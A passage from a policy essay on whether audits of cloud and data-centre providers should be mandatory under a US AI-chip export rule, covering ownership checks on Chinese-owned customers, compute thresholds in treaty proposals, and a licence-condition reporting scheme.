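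Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That shift would also make the provider's job harder, because reinforcement learning is the kind of training most easily mistaken for serving users. A scheme based on total computing would not require the provider to tell the two apart, but it would count a lot of harmless work.

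International proposals can require much finer records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. At 34% utilisation, about 380 H100s could reach the training limit in 90 days. Thousands of ordinary companies might be subject to monitoring, including small clouds that have never had an outside audit of their accelerators. Countries that distrust each other would also be unlikely to accept reports from auditors hired by each other's companies.

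### Whether to make the audits mandatory

The best argument for mandatory audits is that § 744.24 already depends on facts that the provider has a financial reason to get wrong. A Chinese-owned customer renting 2,000 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour brings in about $35 million a year. The provider decides how thoroughly to investigate that customer's ownership, and no independent party has to check its conclusion. If IFP's estimate is about right, China's remote access is equivalent to more than 1,300 times the rule's limit, so the rule could affect a lot of revenue.

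Voluntary audits are unlikely to fill this gap. The "knowledge" standard can discourage them, because an auditor who reports that a customer probably has a Chinese parent gives the provider knowledge of it. Deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence, but a company's lawyers may still prefer to ask fewer questions and write less down. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about whether past arrangements were legal, so an audit of last year's allocations could create evidence against the company that paid for it. A mandatory audit would at least remove the choice and apply equally to careful and careless providers.

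A US rule on sensitive personal data, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), offers a precedent for such a requirement. It has sections on due diligence and audits, and covers certain transactions that could give countries such as China access to Americans' data. An American company can therefore face an audit requirement over a vendor contract that gives a foreign company access to health records, but § 744.24 apparently imposes no such requirement on a data centre that rents thousands of H100s to the same company.

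Audits would also provide figures for judging the export rule. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) says it is unclear how the government will measure enforcement success. A reasonable start would be a yearly total of the capacity providers supplied to covered companies, with and without licences.

The case against requiring audits is strongest for training runs, because no law yet defines what the provider must do. If Congress required an "AI compute audit" without first creating a duty to identify and report large runs, auditors would test the security controls they already know. Providers would in effect pay for a second SOC 2 report, and the public might believe that someone was watching for secret training runs. That would probably be worse than no audit, since a clean report would give regulators a reason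 to stop looking.

Mandatory audits could also push customers elsewhere. A Chinese-owned developer that doesn't want an American-appointed auditor inspecting its records might move to a provider using Chinese chips, which the US rule doesn't cover. This is a serious objection if the aim is to know about every large training run, because a run that moves to an uncooperative country becomes harder to observe, but less of one if the aim is to deny Chinese companies American computing power.

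Foreign governments may object too. Section 744.24 applies to data centres worldwide, and Singapore's ministries said they were consulting companies about its impact on business, according to EconoTimes. They also said they "do not condone" the use of ties to Singapore to get round other countries' laws. A local auditor accepted by both governments would probably meet less resistance than a team sent from Washington, and would be better able to handle local privacy law.

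BIS could start with a narrow requirement that doesn't need a new statute, because it can already attach conditions to export licences. It could require a provider that wants to serve covered companies above the limit to submit an independent report every six months. The report would cover those customers' ultimate parents, the peak TPP each customer held and every reallocation that raised that peak. The auditor's work would have clear limits, and the provider would have a strong reason to cooperate because it could lose the licence.

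This would miss providers that should have applied for a licence and did not, so BIS would still need spot checks based on chip sales. It would also reveal little about domestic training runs. To cover those, a legislature would first have to create a duty to report large runs and preserve allocation logs, preferably with the cloud provider confirming the developer's figure. The legislature could then limit mandatory audits to providers with enough accelerators to host a run above the threshold.
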